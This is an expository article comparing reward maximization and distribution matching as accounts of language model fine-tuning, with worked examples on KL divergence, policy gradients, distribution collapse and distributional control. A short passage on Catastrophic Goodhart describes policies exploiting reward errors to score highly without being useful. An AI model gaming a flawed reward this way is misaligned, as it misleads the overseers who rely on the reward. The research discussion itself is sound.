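# Distribution matching and reward maximization as two descriptions of language model fine-tuning

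## Language models as probability distributions, and what fine-tuning changes

A language model is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns a probability to every possible text. Developers first train it to predict a very large collection of writing. They then fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller, more deliberately chosen signal, so that it answers questions helpfully or solves problems correctly. Researchers describe fine-tuning in two ways. One is reward maximization, in which training makes the average score of the model's outputs as high as possible. The other is distribution matching, in which the developer first specifies a probability distribution over texts and then trains the model to approximate it. One widely used form of reinforcement learning for language models fits both descriptions.

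### A probability for every text

Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, define a language model as a probability distribution over all finite strings of symbols from some alphabet. For current models the symbols are tokens: words, pieces of words or single characters. Nobody could write such a distribution out, since there are infinitely many strings, so the network computes it piece by piece. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for each possible next token, and one of the options is a special symbol that ends the text. The probability of a whole text x, made of the tokens x₁ to x_T, is the product of the probabilities along the way:

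a(x) = a(x₁) · a(x₂ | x₁) · … · a(end | x₁ … x_T)

The letter a stands for the base model, the network before fine-tuning. Suppose that after some question it gives the token "Yes" a probability of 0.4, then a full stop 0.5, then the end symbol 0.9. The complete reply "Yes." has probability 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.18. The probability of a page of prose is the product of hundreds of such factors and is therefore tiny, which is why most formulas in this field use logarithms.

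For some models, these products do not add up to 1 over all finite texts. Du and colleagues construct a toy model with two letters in which the letter b is always followed by another b. Any text containing b therefore never ends, and the finite texts have a total probability of one third. They also prove that the products always add up to 1 for models built on the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, so these models do define a probability distribution over whole texts.

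Generating text means sampling from this distribution. The program draws a first token according to its probability, appends it, draws the next, and stops when it draws the end symbol. Two runs on the same question can therefore give different answers, and over many runs each answer appears about as often as its probability implies. A prompt narrows the distribution to texts that begin with that prompt. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) writes the probability of an answer given a prompt as the probability of the prompt and answer together, divided by the probability of the prompt. From here on, the prompt is fixed and omitted from the notation, so a(x) is the probability of answer x given that prompt.

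### What fine-tuning moves

Pretraining raises the probability of whatever text is in the training data. That text includes insults, people's private details, and claims that are false, or true only in a narrow context (Korbak, 2024, *Aligning language models with human preferences*). A base model that imitates web text very well can therefore still be a poor assistant.

Fine-tuning adjusts the network's weights, which changes the next-token probabilities and therefore the probability of every complete text. The symbol π denotes the model being fine-tuned, which usually starts as a copy of the original model, a. Because π's probabilities must still sum to 1, raising the probability of one answer lowers the total probability of the others.

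Fine-tuning can shift a model's distribution in ways that nobody chose. In *MaD-RL*, an experiment at Meta, Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) first trained a small Qwen model to write solutions to mathematics problems in five languages, in nearly equal shares. They then fine-tuned it using a score based only on whether the final answer was correct. Answers in any of the five languages could earn full marks, so the score left the proportions open. The model nevertheless drifted towards Chinese on a set of grade-school problems and towards Spanish on a set of competition problems.

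### Where the reward comes from

The score in that experiment is an example of a reward: a number r(x) attached to each output. It can come from several places.

The reward r can come from human judgment. Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI showed people four continuations of the same passage and asked them to pick the best. They then trained a second network, a reward model, to predict these choices, and used its output as r. For tuning style, 5,000 comparisons were enough for people to prefer the tuned model's continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. The labels are noisy, so a small difference between two learned rewards may not mean much. On four-way choices about sentiment and summaries, the researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

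A classifier can also supply the reward. In the same work, Ziegler and colleagues trained one to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, and rewarded text by the log odds that it was positive. For programming and mathematics, a program can check the answer. Kulkarni and colleagues ran generated code against a full set of tests and compared final answers in mathematics with a reference. Using such checks as rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

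Moral questions have no test suite, so researchers have tried using a model as the judge. In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to imitate GPT-5's verdicts on whether an answer met a list of expert-written criteria. Its verdicts agreed with GPT-5's 87% of the time on one part of the benchmark and 69% on the other. Such a reward approximates verdicts that are themselves approximate, even though the formulas treat r(x) as given.

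### An example with four answers

A case small enough to do by hand will recur in what follows. One prompt has exactly four possible answers.

| Answer | Base probability a(x) | Reward r(x) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 |
| C | 0.15 | 1 |
| D | 0.05 | 1.1 |

The base model's most probable answer, A, has a reward of 0. B and C have equal rewards, but B is twice as probable as C. D is rare, and its reward is 0.1 higher than theirs, which might reflect real quality or noise in the reward. Weighting each answer's reward by its probability gives the base model an average reward of 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.055 = 0.505.

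Almost any sensible fine-tuning will take probability away from A. Deciding how to divide it among B, C and D is harder, and the two descriptions will lead to different answers.

*On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak et al., 2022) compares reward maximization and distribution matching under those names. Reward maximization requires the developer to specify a score for each output, while distribution matching requires a target distribution, written p, that gives the probability each output should have. A target distribution can express some aims that a fixed score on single texts cannot, such as having half of a model's texts mention a woman. A fixed score cannot express this aim because no single text meets or breaks the requirement.

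### Measuring how far apart two distributions are

Both approaches need a way to say how much one distribution differs from another. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions P and Q over the same set of texts,

KL(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of P from Q is the average, weighted by P, of the logarithm of each text's probability under P divided by its probability under Q. It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats.

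Take a tuned model π that gives A, B, C and D the probabilities 0.10, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10. (These numbers are for the arithmetic only, and neither description recommends them.) Its average reward is 0.91. Its divergence from the base model is

KL(π‖a) = 0.10 · ln(0.10/0.50) + 0.50 · ln(0.50/0.30) + 0.30 · ln(0.30/0.15) + 0.10 · ln(0.10/0.05) ≈ 0.37

Swapping the arguments gives

KL(a‖π) = 0.50 · ln(0.50/0.10) + 0.30 · ln(0.30/0.50) + 0.15 · ln(0.15/0.30) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.10) ≈ 0.51

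Most of the gap comes from answer A, whose probability has changed fivefold. That change has a weight of 0.10 in the average under π and 0.50 in the average under a.

The gap between the two directions of KL divergence can be much larger. If π drops A and keeps the other three answers in their old proportions, at 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the probability of each remaining answer doubles, so KL(π‖a) is ln 2, about 0.69. KL(a‖π) is infinite, because the base model gives half its probability to an answer that π can never produce. Because of this asymmetry, experts call KL divergence a distance only loosely.

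The two orders of KL divergence have names when they compare a target p with the model π in training. Forward KL, KL(p‖π), averages over samples from the target, while reverse KL, KL(π‖p), averages over the model's own samples. Lambert uses this difference to distinguish them in *Lecture 10*, part of a course on fine-tuning methods. If the model cannot reproduce the target exactly, the choice affects whether it tends to concentrate on part of the target or spread over all of it.

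The direction of the KL divergence also matters in practice because it determines which distribution to sample from. Unlike the sum over four answers, the sum over all texts is too large to compute, so practitioners estimate it. To estimate KL(π‖a), they sample texts from π, compute the log probability of each under both networks, and average the differences. Sampling from π is easy because it is built to generate text. If a target distribution is defined only by a formula, there may be no direct way to sample from it, which makes an average over its samples harder to estimate.

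### How the two approaches arose

*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) applied a policy gradient method, which adjusts a model according to the rewards of outputs it has sampled, to text generation with any chosen reward. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) tuned networks that generated melodies and molecules. They worried that training on reward would overwrite what the networks had learned from data, so they kept a frozen copy of the original network and subtracted KL(π‖a), the divergence of the tuned network π from the frozen copy a, from the reward. Ziegler and colleagues applied this KL penalty to GPT-2, with a weight β that sets how much each unit of divergence lowers the reward. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) introduced distributional control in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*. They specified properties that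 the whole distribution should have, for example that every text is about sports and half of them mention a female character. They then worked out which distribution with those properties lies closest to the base model, and trained a network to approximate it. The KL penalty has since become less common. Lambert reports that several recipes from 2026, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, omit it.

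### Two questions

Whether the two descriptions differ in what they train depends largely on the objective a training run actually optimizes, whatever its developers call it, and on how close the run gets to the optimum. Korbak and colleagues proved that maximizing reward with a KL penalty has the same solution as minimizing the reverse KL to one particular target, which a, r and β together determine. In his thesis, Korbak calls reinforcement learning from human feedback a special case of distribution matching, which he regards as strictly more general. The usual classification of algorithms fits poorly with this result. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, put most current methods in a reward-maximizing group and contrast it with a distribution-matching group, but their standard objective for the first group includes an optional penalty. That objective belongs to both groups if the penalty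 is a KL penalty with a positive weight, but the equivalence disappears if the weight is zero.

The two descriptions can suggest different things about a trained model's goals. *Definitions*, the glossary of Lambert's textbook *RLHF Book*, has one entry that defines "policy", the usual name for π, as a probability distribution over possible completions, and another that defines it as a strategy or rule that an agent follows in deciding what to do. Both definitions fit the same network. Someone who hears that a model "maximizes reward" may infer that reward is its goal and that it would keep seeking reward in circumstances unlike its training, while someone who hears that it "approximates a distribution" may infer that it has no goals. The mathematics can be correct without supporting either inference.

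## The reward maximization view: the tuned model is a policy

On the reward maximization view, the tuned model is a policy, and training changes it so that its actions earn more reward. An action could be a single token, chosen in light of the text so far. The reward usually arrives only when the answer is complete, however, so theorists often treat the whole answer as one action. The policy π then chooses answer x with probability π(x), and its quality is the average reward of its choices:

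J(π) = E_{x∼π}[r(x)] = Σₓ π(x) · r(x)

E_{x∼π} is the average over texts sampled from π. In the four-answer example, J = π(B) + π(C) + 1.1 · π(D), which is 0.505 for the base model.

### The policy gradient

Training needs to know how J changes when the network's weights, written θ, change slightly. The reward of a given text does not depend on the weights, so

∇J = Σₓ r(x) · ∇π(x)

This sum runs over all texts and is not an average under any distribution, so sampling cannot estimate it directly. A step from elementary calculus solves the problem. The derivative of log π(x) is ∇π(x)/π(x), so ∇π(x) = π(x) · ∇log π(x), and substituting this gives

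∇J = E_{x∼π}[ r(x) · ∇log π(x) ]

The gradient is now an average over the policy's own samples. REINFORCE, the algorithm built on this gradient, samples texts, scores them, and adjusts the weights to raise each text's log probability in proportion to its reward. It never differentiates the reward, so the reward can come from a test suite or a person's judgment.

With few samples, the gradient estimate is noisy. The standard remedy is to subtract a constant baseline, usually the policy's current average reward, from every reward. Korbak and colleagues show that this leaves the average gradient unchanged. The probabilities always sum to 1, so the extra term is on average the derivative of a constant, which is zero. A's reward is 0, so sampling A has no effect without a baseline, but with a baseline of 0.505 it lowers A's probability.

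The two refinements of REINFORCE most used today are proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). PPO limits how far one update can move the policy, and GRPO computes its baseline from several answers to the same prompt. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* that both still maximize essentially the same objective, the expected reward.

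The gradient for each answer is weighted by the probability the policy already gives it. In a model with just four adjustable numbers, one per answer, and probabilities proportional to their exponentials, the exact gradient for each number is π(x) · (r(x) − J). One step of size 1 from the base model takes A from 0.50 to about 0.41 and B from 0.30 to about 0.37. D has the highest reward but rises only from 0.050 to 0.054. A run that stops early can therefore produce a policy far from the optimum of its objective.

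### Where the objective leads

J is linear in π because it is an average of the rewards, weighted by the policy's probabilities. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, and it equals that number only if all the weight lies there. The best policy in the example therefore always answers D, for an average reward of 1.1. B and C get zero probability because their rewards are 0.1 lower. A gap of 0.001 would have the same effect, even if it were an error in the reward model.

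*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) attributes this distribution collapse to a fault in the objective. Better exploration would not prevent it, because even after sampling every possible text, the policy would still converge on the one with the highest reward. Experiments with REINFORCE have also produced collapse.

When answers tie for the highest reward, more than one policy is optimal. If D's reward were 1, like those of B and C, every policy that avoided A would be optimal. One that gave B, C and D probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would have the same expected reward as one that always answered B. Such ties are normal when a program marks answers right or wrong, and the expected reward is then the probability of a correct answer. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that several training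 methods maximize some function h of that probability, averaged over questions. Plain reward maximization has h(t) = t, and fine-tuning on correct samples alone has something close to h(t) = log t. The choice of h affects how much weight hard questions get, but not how the model divides its probability among the correct answers to one question.

When all correct answers earn the same reward, any distribution over them has the same expected reward, so any narrowing to a few of them must come from how training proceeds. This weakens a common criticism of the reward maximization view. According to *GFlowRL* (2026), PPO and GRPO tend to concentrate probability on the single highest-reward mode, or cluster of similar outputs, but that describes the optimum only when rewards differ.

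Huang and colleagues describe one way this can happen. They first derive an ideal update, in which the new distribution q maximizes expected reward minus β · KL(π‖q), where π is the current policy. The solution multiplies each answer's probability by β/(λ − r(x)), where the constant λ makes the new probabilities sum to 1. With β = 1, the probabilities in the example become about 0.29, 0.42, 0.21 and 0.08. Answers with equal rewards get equal multipliers, so B remains twice as probable as C.

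Real updates depart from this ideal. In the model with four adjustable numbers, one exact gradient step already raises the ratio of B to C from 2 to 2.15. Sampling also adds noise. Suppose only B and C remain, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and chance is equally likely to move them to 0.8 and 0.2 or to 0.6 and 0.4. The average probabilities stay the same, but the average entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, falls from 0.61 to 0.59. The next round of samples comes from the shifted policy, so the noise accumulates. Huang and colleagues prove that, if entropy is a concave function of the weights along each possible update, expected entropy falls in this way even when every output earns a reward of 1 and losing variety therefore doesn't increase the reward.

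### The case for giving the best answer

Some of the best defences of reward maximization came from readers of a 2022 blog post in which Korbak presented the collapse argument. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, agreed with much of the post but disputed that collapse onto the best output is generally a fault. He argued that a model should usually give the output that looks best given its beliefs, and that the best choice is not random.

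The post had already argued that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, nobody would want a language model that produced only the single best text. The mathematics is right, but it is an objection only for some uses. Someone who needs one answer to one question loses nothing if the model always gives D, as long as r includes everything that makes an answer good. A person who wants ten ideas for a story does lose something, but in that case the reward has left out the variety that the person values.

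Christiano's remedy is to put diversity into the reward. The four answers show that this can work. Draw two answers independently, add their rewards, and subtract 1 if they are the same. The average score is

2 · Σₓ π(x) · r(x) − Σₓ π(x)²

This objective is no longer linear in π. Its optimum gives B, C and D probabilities of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, for a score of 1.74, compared with 1.2 for always answering D. Collapse therefore results from giving single texts fixed rewards, not from maximization itself. For a model that makes several attempts and remembers them, Christiano suggests an even simpler approach, which is to reward it for solving the problem given that the earlier attempts failed. Repeating a failed answer would then earn nothing.

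Rewarding diversity still requires someone to decide what counts as the same answer and how heavily to penalize repetition. Christiano granted that this is difficult in the short run, and he saw closeness to web text as a stopgap. Korbak replied that web text may be valuable in itself because it contains human knowledge, ways of reasoning and values. If the tuned model stays close to web text, the reward model has to be reliable only on similar texts. This is a good reason to rely on the base model while rewards are poor, but it does not show that the proportions found in web text are the right ones for ten story ideas, so Christiano's argument still holds on that point.

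Christiano gave two practical reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy exploring, and it slows the policy's changes enough for the reward model to keep up. Otherwise the policy could drift into texts on which the learned reward no longer tracks what people want. Another participant objected that this treats the problem as temporary. If feedback on hard questions, such as whether a model is telling the truth, never becomes good enough to optimize fully, they argued, staying close to existing data remains a necessary protection.

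That objection holds against maximizing any reward known to contain errors, as learned rewards do. But it concerns only flawed rewards, so it gives no reason to want variety for its own sake. The protection also has limits. *Catastrophic Goodhart* distinguishes two kinds of reward error.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that if large errors in the reward are rare enough ("light-tailed"), loosening the KL penalty lets the optimal policy become arbitrarily good. If the errors are heavy-tailed, however, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. A policy can raise its average reward by putting just a little probability on a few greatly overrated texts, which barely increases the KL divergence.

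Jacob Hilton, another alignment researcher, noted that fine-tuning at the time changed the policy only a little, and he expected any method to work if it raised reward while limiting that change. Suitably tuned PPO could do so without a KL penalty, because PPO already limits how fast the policy changes. He thought the trade-off between trying new outputs and exploiting known ones, which reinforcement learning researchers have long studied, would matter if training went much further.

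Later practice fits the claim about the penalty. Lambert shows a run in which a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model was trained with GRPO and β = 0. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed, while the divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated. Lambert regards this pattern as healthy, though reward and divergence don't measure how varied the answers remained. Even the early use of the penalty looks like a limit on how much the model could change. Ziegler and colleagues chose a desired level of divergence and used a controller that adjusted β by up to 2% per update to reach it. Because β helps determine the target distribution, each adjustment to β changed that distribution too.

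Korbak replied to Hilton that early stopping and PPO's limits act as implicit KL penalties, so one can still describe training with them as updating the base model's distribution. This is only partly convincing, because PPO limits each step relative to a recent version of the policy, and many small steps can lead far from the base model. Korbak also argued that exploration cannot prevent collapse, since "the optimal policy itself is the problem." For a fixed reward with a single best text, this follows from linearity. It does not refute Hilton's claim, because he was describing runs that stop well short of the optimum.

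### Answering well without copying the answerer

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal argument for the reward maximization view. Its learner sees questions, each with one correct answer from a demonstrator, but never sees a reward, as in supervised fine-tuning, where a model trains on worked examples. The learner aims to be correct almost as often as the demonstrator, and it need not give the same answers in the same proportions. For example, a proof that would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad can be written in countless ways, differing even in word choice and punctuation, and any of them would be good enough.

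Answering well requires knowing only which answers are correct, while copying the demonstrator requires knowing how often that person would choose each correct answer. Joshi and colleagues therefore assume that the true rule for correctness belongs to a known finite set R of candidate rules, and they assume nothing about how the demonstrator chooses among correct answers. They prove that when the demonstrator is always correct, this is strictly weaker than the usual assumption that the demonstrator's whole distribution belongs to a small known set.

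Maximum likelihood, the standard method, makes the demonstrated answers as probable as possible, but it can fail under the weaker assumption. Joshi and colleagues prove this even for a natural simplification in which each candidate rule predicts all its correct answers with equal probability. Suppose the true rule accepts 11 answers to some question, a false rule accepts 10, and the two share only one answer. If the demonstrator always gives that shared answer, the false rule assigns it a probability of 1/10 and the true rule only 1/11. Maximum likelihood then picks the false rule, however many demonstrations there are, and the resulting model is right a tenth of the time.

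Their own method succeeds by keeping a weight for every candidate rule, starting at 1:

1. Give the answer whose accepting rules have the greatest total weight.
2. Look at the demonstration, and delete every rule that rejects it.
3. Double the weight of every rule that accepts the demonstration but rejects the answer given.

The total weight never grows, because the learner gives the answer with the most weight behind it, so the deletions remove at least as much weight as the doublings add. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true rule, so after M mistakes that weight is 2^M. That weight cannot exceed the starting total, |R|, so M is at most log₂|R|. With a million candidate rules, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes on any sequence of questions, even though it is never told which answers were wrong. For a fixed training set, the number of examples needed to come within ε of a perfect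 demonstrator's accuracy grows as log|R|/ε.

In the extreme case where every answer to every question is correct, a learner can maximize reward without any data. But if there are infinitely many possible questions, no number of examples would let it reproduce a particular demonstrator's distribution.

These theorems limit the number of examples needed, but not the computing time. The method stores a weight for each rule and searches over all possible answers, which is infeasible if the rules are all the settings of a large neural network. The theorems also assume that any correct answer will do. Varied answers can still help under that assumption. Joshi and colleagues extend the method to a learner that submits k answers and succeeds if at least one is correct (pass@k). The learner picks each new answer to satisfy rules that its earlier answers did not, which lowers the limit on mistakes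 to the logarithm of |R| in base k + 1. With a million rules and three answers, it makes at most 9 mistakes. This supports Christiano's position, since the learner varies its answers because the objective rewards variety.

The impossibility result applies to distribution matching only when the learner must infer the target distribution from examples. A developer who writes the target as a formula has no unknown demonstrator to reconstruct, and the difficulty is then training a network to approximate the target.

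## The distribution matching view: specify a target distribution, then approximate it

Distribution matching separates the problem of choosing a target distribution from the problem of approximating it. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) classifies fine-tuning methods by how they handle these two problems. This separation makes failures easier to diagnose, since a disappointing model may have had a badly chosen target or may be far from a good one.

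Generation with distributional control, which Khalifa and colleagues introduced in 2020, treats specifying the target distribution and approximating it as separate steps throughout. Researchers still use its mathematics, but its experiments are dated. They used the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and texts of 25 to 40 tokens.

### From requirements to a target

The developer first chooses features. A feature φ(x) is a number computed from a text x, often 1 or 0. In the earlier sports example, φ₁(x) is 1 if a classifier judges that x is about sports, and φ₂(x) is 1 if x mentions a female character. For each feature, the developer then sets μ, its target average over all the model's texts. Setting μ to 1 for φ₁ requires every text to be about sports, because a single exception would lower the average. Khalifa and colleagues call this a pointwise constraint. Setting μ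 to 0.5 for φ₂ requires half the texts to mention a female character, which is a distributional constraint.

Many distributions meet such requirements, including some that only ever produce two memorized sentences. The method picks the one closest to the base model, as measured by KL(p‖a). In open-ended writing there are no reference answers, so the base model is the best available standard of fluency. The closest distribution has the form

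p(x) = a(x) · exp(λ·φ(x)) / Z

Here λ·φ(x) is short for λ₁φ₁(x) + λ₂φ₂(x) + …, with one coefficient λ for each feature. A positive coefficient raises the probability of texts with that feature, and a negative one lowers it.

The numerator, P(x), is an energy-based model, which gives every text a non-negative score. The scores need not add up to 1. Dividing each score by their total, the partition function Z = Σₓ P(x), turns them into a probability distribution. The term "energy-based" comes from physics, where the score is exp(−E(x)) and E(x) is the energy of state x.

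A short calculation shows why no other distribution does better. Let c be any distribution that meets the same requirements. The logarithm of p(x)/a(x) is λ·φ(x) − log Z, and its average under c is λ·μ − log Z, because c has the required averages. Therefore

KL(c‖a) = KL(c‖p) + λ·μ − log Z

The last two terms are the same for every c that meets the requirements, and setting c = p shows that they sum to KL(p‖a). Any other c that meets them is therefore farther from the base model than p is, by exactly KL(c‖p). Khalifa and colleagues rely on a more general theorem by Imre Csiszár and Paul Shields, which also covers cases where a coefficient would have to be infinite.

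The formula generalizes the maximum entropy principle, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957. If a base model gave each of N possible texts the same probability, KL(c‖a) would equal log N minus the entropy of c, so the closest distribution would be the one with the highest entropy that met the requirements. With a pretrained model as the starting point, the principle is to change the distribution no more than is needed to meet the requirements.

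Two texts with the same features have the same value of exp(λ·φ(x)), so their relative odds stay as they were in the base model. This preserves fluency and variety, but also any fault that the features don't measure. If a developer balances biographies only by gender, the women described will have the same mix of professions as in the base model.

### Filtering out wrong answers

If every requirement is pointwise, the formula becomes simpler. Let b(x) be 1 when a text meets all of them and 0 otherwise. Texts that pass all have the same features, so the exponential is a constant and drops out:

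p(x) = a(x) · b(x) / Z

In the four-answer example, suppose b rejects A. The scores of B, C and D are then their base probabilities, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Dividing these by their sum, Z = 0.5, gives target probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

For a filter like this, Z is the share of the base model's samples that pass, and the target's divergence from the base model is ln(1/Z), which here is the 0.69 nats found earlier. A model that always answered D would also avoid A, but its divergence from the base model would be ln 20, or about 3.00 nats. The extra 2.30 nats are that model's divergence from the target p.

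*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) applies the filtered target to theorem proving, where b(x) is the result from a program that checks proofs. The paper describes the target as the distribution closest to the base model among those that give only correct answers.

The filter never changes the odds between two correct answers. B remains twice as probable as C only because it was twice as probable under the base model, and D's slightly higher reward has no effect. This is reasonable if passing the check is all that matters and the base model's other tendencies are harmless, but the filter can't correct those tendencies if they are wrong.

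### Requiring a share

Khalifa and colleagues also worked with a version of GPT-2 that they had first tuned on Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of the biographies it generated were about women. Suppose that the goal is 50%, with φ(x) = 1 for a biography of a woman and 0 for any other. The total score of the women's biographies is 0.074 · exp(λ), and that of the others is 0.926. The two halves are equal when

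λ = ln(0.926/0.074) ≈ 2.53

Z is then 0.926 + 0.926 = 1.852. Each woman's biography becomes about 6.8 times as probable as before, and each of the others becomes about 0.54 times as probable. The cost in divergence from the base model is

KL(p‖a) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.074) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.926) ≈ 0.65 nats

That is slightly less than the cost of filtering out A in the four-answer example.

Developers can combine shares with filters, and they can add requirements one at a time. Suppose A is filtered out and C and D are in verse. Verse then makes up 40% of the filtered target. Raising it to 50% multiplies the scores of C and D by 1.5 and gives B, C and D probabilities of 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. Imposing both requirements at once gives the same distribution.

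A fixed reward on individual texts cannot make a 50% share of texts with a given feature the only optimum. Let r₁ be the highest reward of any text with the feature, and r₀ the highest of any text without it. If a share s of a model's texts have the feature, its average reward is at most s · r₁ + (1 − s) · r₀. This bound is linear in s, so the best share is 100% if r₁ is larger and 0% if r₀ is larger. If they are equal, every share is equally good. This limitation still motivates new methods, such as that of Kulkarni and colleagues, which rewards answers according to the mix of categories in a batch.

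Korbak and colleagues conclude that reward maximization cannot define distributional constraints when the reward depends on a single text. This is right for reward alone, but a KL penalty changes the optimum. If the penalty has weight β and the reward is 2.53β for each woman's biography and 0 for any other, the unique optimum is the target distribution, with 50% women's biographies. The value 2.53 depends on the base model's share of women's biographies, 7.4%, so it would differ for another base model. It does not measure how good any one biography is. Someone has to start from the desired share and work backwards to the reward, as distributional control does.

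### Finding the coefficients

With one yes-or-no feature, a developer can solve for λ by hand. With several overlapping features this is no longer practical, so Khalifa and colleagues estimate the coefficients by importance sampling, a way to estimate averages under one distribution using samples from another. The procedure is as follows:

1. Sample many texts from the base model (20,000 in the experiments with shares) and compute their features.
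2. Give each text the weight exp(λ·φ(x)), which is the ratio of its score P(x) to its base probability.
3. Take the weighted average of each feature. This estimates the average that the feature would have under the target for that choice of λ.
4. Adjust λ by gradient descent until the estimated averages are close to the desired ones.

If 740 of 10,000 sampled biographies are about women, the estimated share in step 3 is 740 · exp(λ) / (740 · exp(λ) + 9,260). It reaches one half at λ ≈ 2.53, as before. The same samples work for every value of λ, so the base model has to generate text only once. The estimate becomes unreliable when a feature is so rare that the sample contains hardly any examples of it.

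### A target that can be scored but not sampled

Scoring a text under the target is easy. The score is a(x), which comes from the base model, multiplied by a factor based on the features, which come from a classifier or word list. We can compute how many times more probable one text is than another without knowing Z, because Z cancels in the ratio.

Generating text from the target is much harder, because the formula for p does not give next-token probabilities. Computing them would require summing the scores of every possible continuation. Suppose each text must contain the word "amazing". After "The film was", the right probability for "dull" depends on how likely "amazing" is to appear later, which the formula does not give.

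One exact method for a filter is to sample from the base model and discard the texts that fail. This takes 1/Z attempts on average for each text kept. Khalifa and colleagues drew a million texts from GPT-2, which took about 48 hours, and 4,600 of them contained "amazing". "Wikileaks" appeared in about 8 texts in 100,000, so each success would take about 12,500 attempts on average. Other sampling methods reach the target in the limit but can be extremely slow. Training a network to approximate the target moves most of this computation into training, and afterwards each text takes one ordinary pass of generation.

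### Distributional policy gradients

The training algorithm comes from Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*. They noticed that turning an energy-based model into a network that generates text resembles training a policy in reinforcement learning. Maximizing the score P(x) as a reward would make the policy collapse, so they trained it to generate each sequence with probability proportional to its score.

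Their objective is equivalent to minimizing the forward KL, KL(p‖π). (Other divergences are possible, and they lead to different approximations.) Only the logarithm of π(x) depends on the network's weights, so

∇KL(p‖π) = −E_{x∼p}[ ∇log π(x) ]

If samples from p were available, training would consist of raising their log probabilities, just as in ordinary supervised training. When they are not, importance sampling helps again. The algorithm samples from another distribution q, called the proposal, and weights each text by how much more probable it is under p:

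∇KL(p‖π) = −(1/Z) · E_{x∼q}[ (P(x)/q(x)) · ∇log π(x) ]

The factor 1/Z is the same for every text and affects only the step size, so the algorithm can omit it and use the weights P(x)/q(x). If q is the base model and the target is the base model restricted to texts that pass a filter, the weights are 1 for those texts and 0 for the rest, so training imitates only the samples that pass.

The policy π can also serve as its own proposal, which makes the update look like REINFORCE with P(x)/π(x) in place of the reward. This ratio is a pseudo-reward, because it depends on the model's own current probabilities. Suppose π currently gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.10, 0.70, 0.15 and 0.05, and the target is the filtered one. The pseudo-rewards are 0 for A, about 0.43 for B, and 1 for both C and D. Subtracting their average under π, 0.5, as a baseline leaves about −0.07 for B and +0.5 for C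 and D. Sampling B now lowers its probability, even though B is correct, because the model already produces B more often than the target's 0.6. A fixed reward of 1 for every correct answer would never lower B's probability in favour of C.

As long as π gives every text some probability, the average of P(x)/π(x) is Z for any policy. Korbak and colleagues therefore point out that the algorithm does not maximize this average, although it looks as if it does. They use Z as the baseline, and because Z stays fixed during training, they can pool estimates of it from many steps. In their test with the word "amazing" and batches of 256 texts, the version with a baseline reached a 50% success rate after about a million samples, and the version without one never did.

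Parshakova and colleagues found that training had difficulty converging when π was its own proposal, probably because the sampling distribution kept changing. They switched to a separate q and replaced it only when π had become better. Khalifa and colleagues developed this into an adaptive scheme:

1. Start with both π and q as copies of the base model.
2. Sample texts from q and update π using the weights P(x)/q(x).
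3. From the same samples, estimate the divergence of p from π and of p from q.
4. If π is now closer to the target, make it the new q, and go back to step 2.

The replacement matters most when successes are rare. Only about one in six batches of 2,048 texts from GPT-2 would contain "Wikileaks", and the network would learn nothing from the rest. Once π produces the word more often, sampling from π yields useful examples in every batch. Khalifa and colleagues compared adaptive and fixed proposals on three words, and the advantage of adapting was larger for rarer words.

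Training on weighted samples can work almost as well as training on samples from the target itself on small problems, though natural language proved harder. Parshakova and colleagues used strings of 30 binary digits that had to contain a certain pattern, where they could also sample from the target directly. Across a range of training set sizes, the weighted method's average test error was within 2% of that of supervised training on target samples.

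### The experiments with filters

Khalifa and colleagues tested 17 pointwise constraints on GPT-2. Nine required a particular word, four required a word from a list on a topic such as politics or kitchens, and four required a classifier's approval, for example as "very positive" or as clickbait. They compared distributional control with three reward maximization methods:

- REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for each text that met the constraint.
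- REINFORCE with the target's score P(x) as the reward.
- PPO with a KL penalty, following Ziegler and colleagues.

Plain REINFORCE soon met the constraints almost every time, but its texts degenerated. For "very positive", it produced strings of praise that repeated words like "quality" and "performance".

REINFORCE on P(x) produced fluent text with almost no variety. For the same constraint, all 10,000 of its samples were one sentence: "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" This collapse is expected when a fixed reward has a single best text. Here, that is the text to which the base model assigns the highest probability among those that satisfy the constraint. In the four-answer example, it would be B. Sampling in proportion to the same P, instead of maximizing it, gives a varied distribution.

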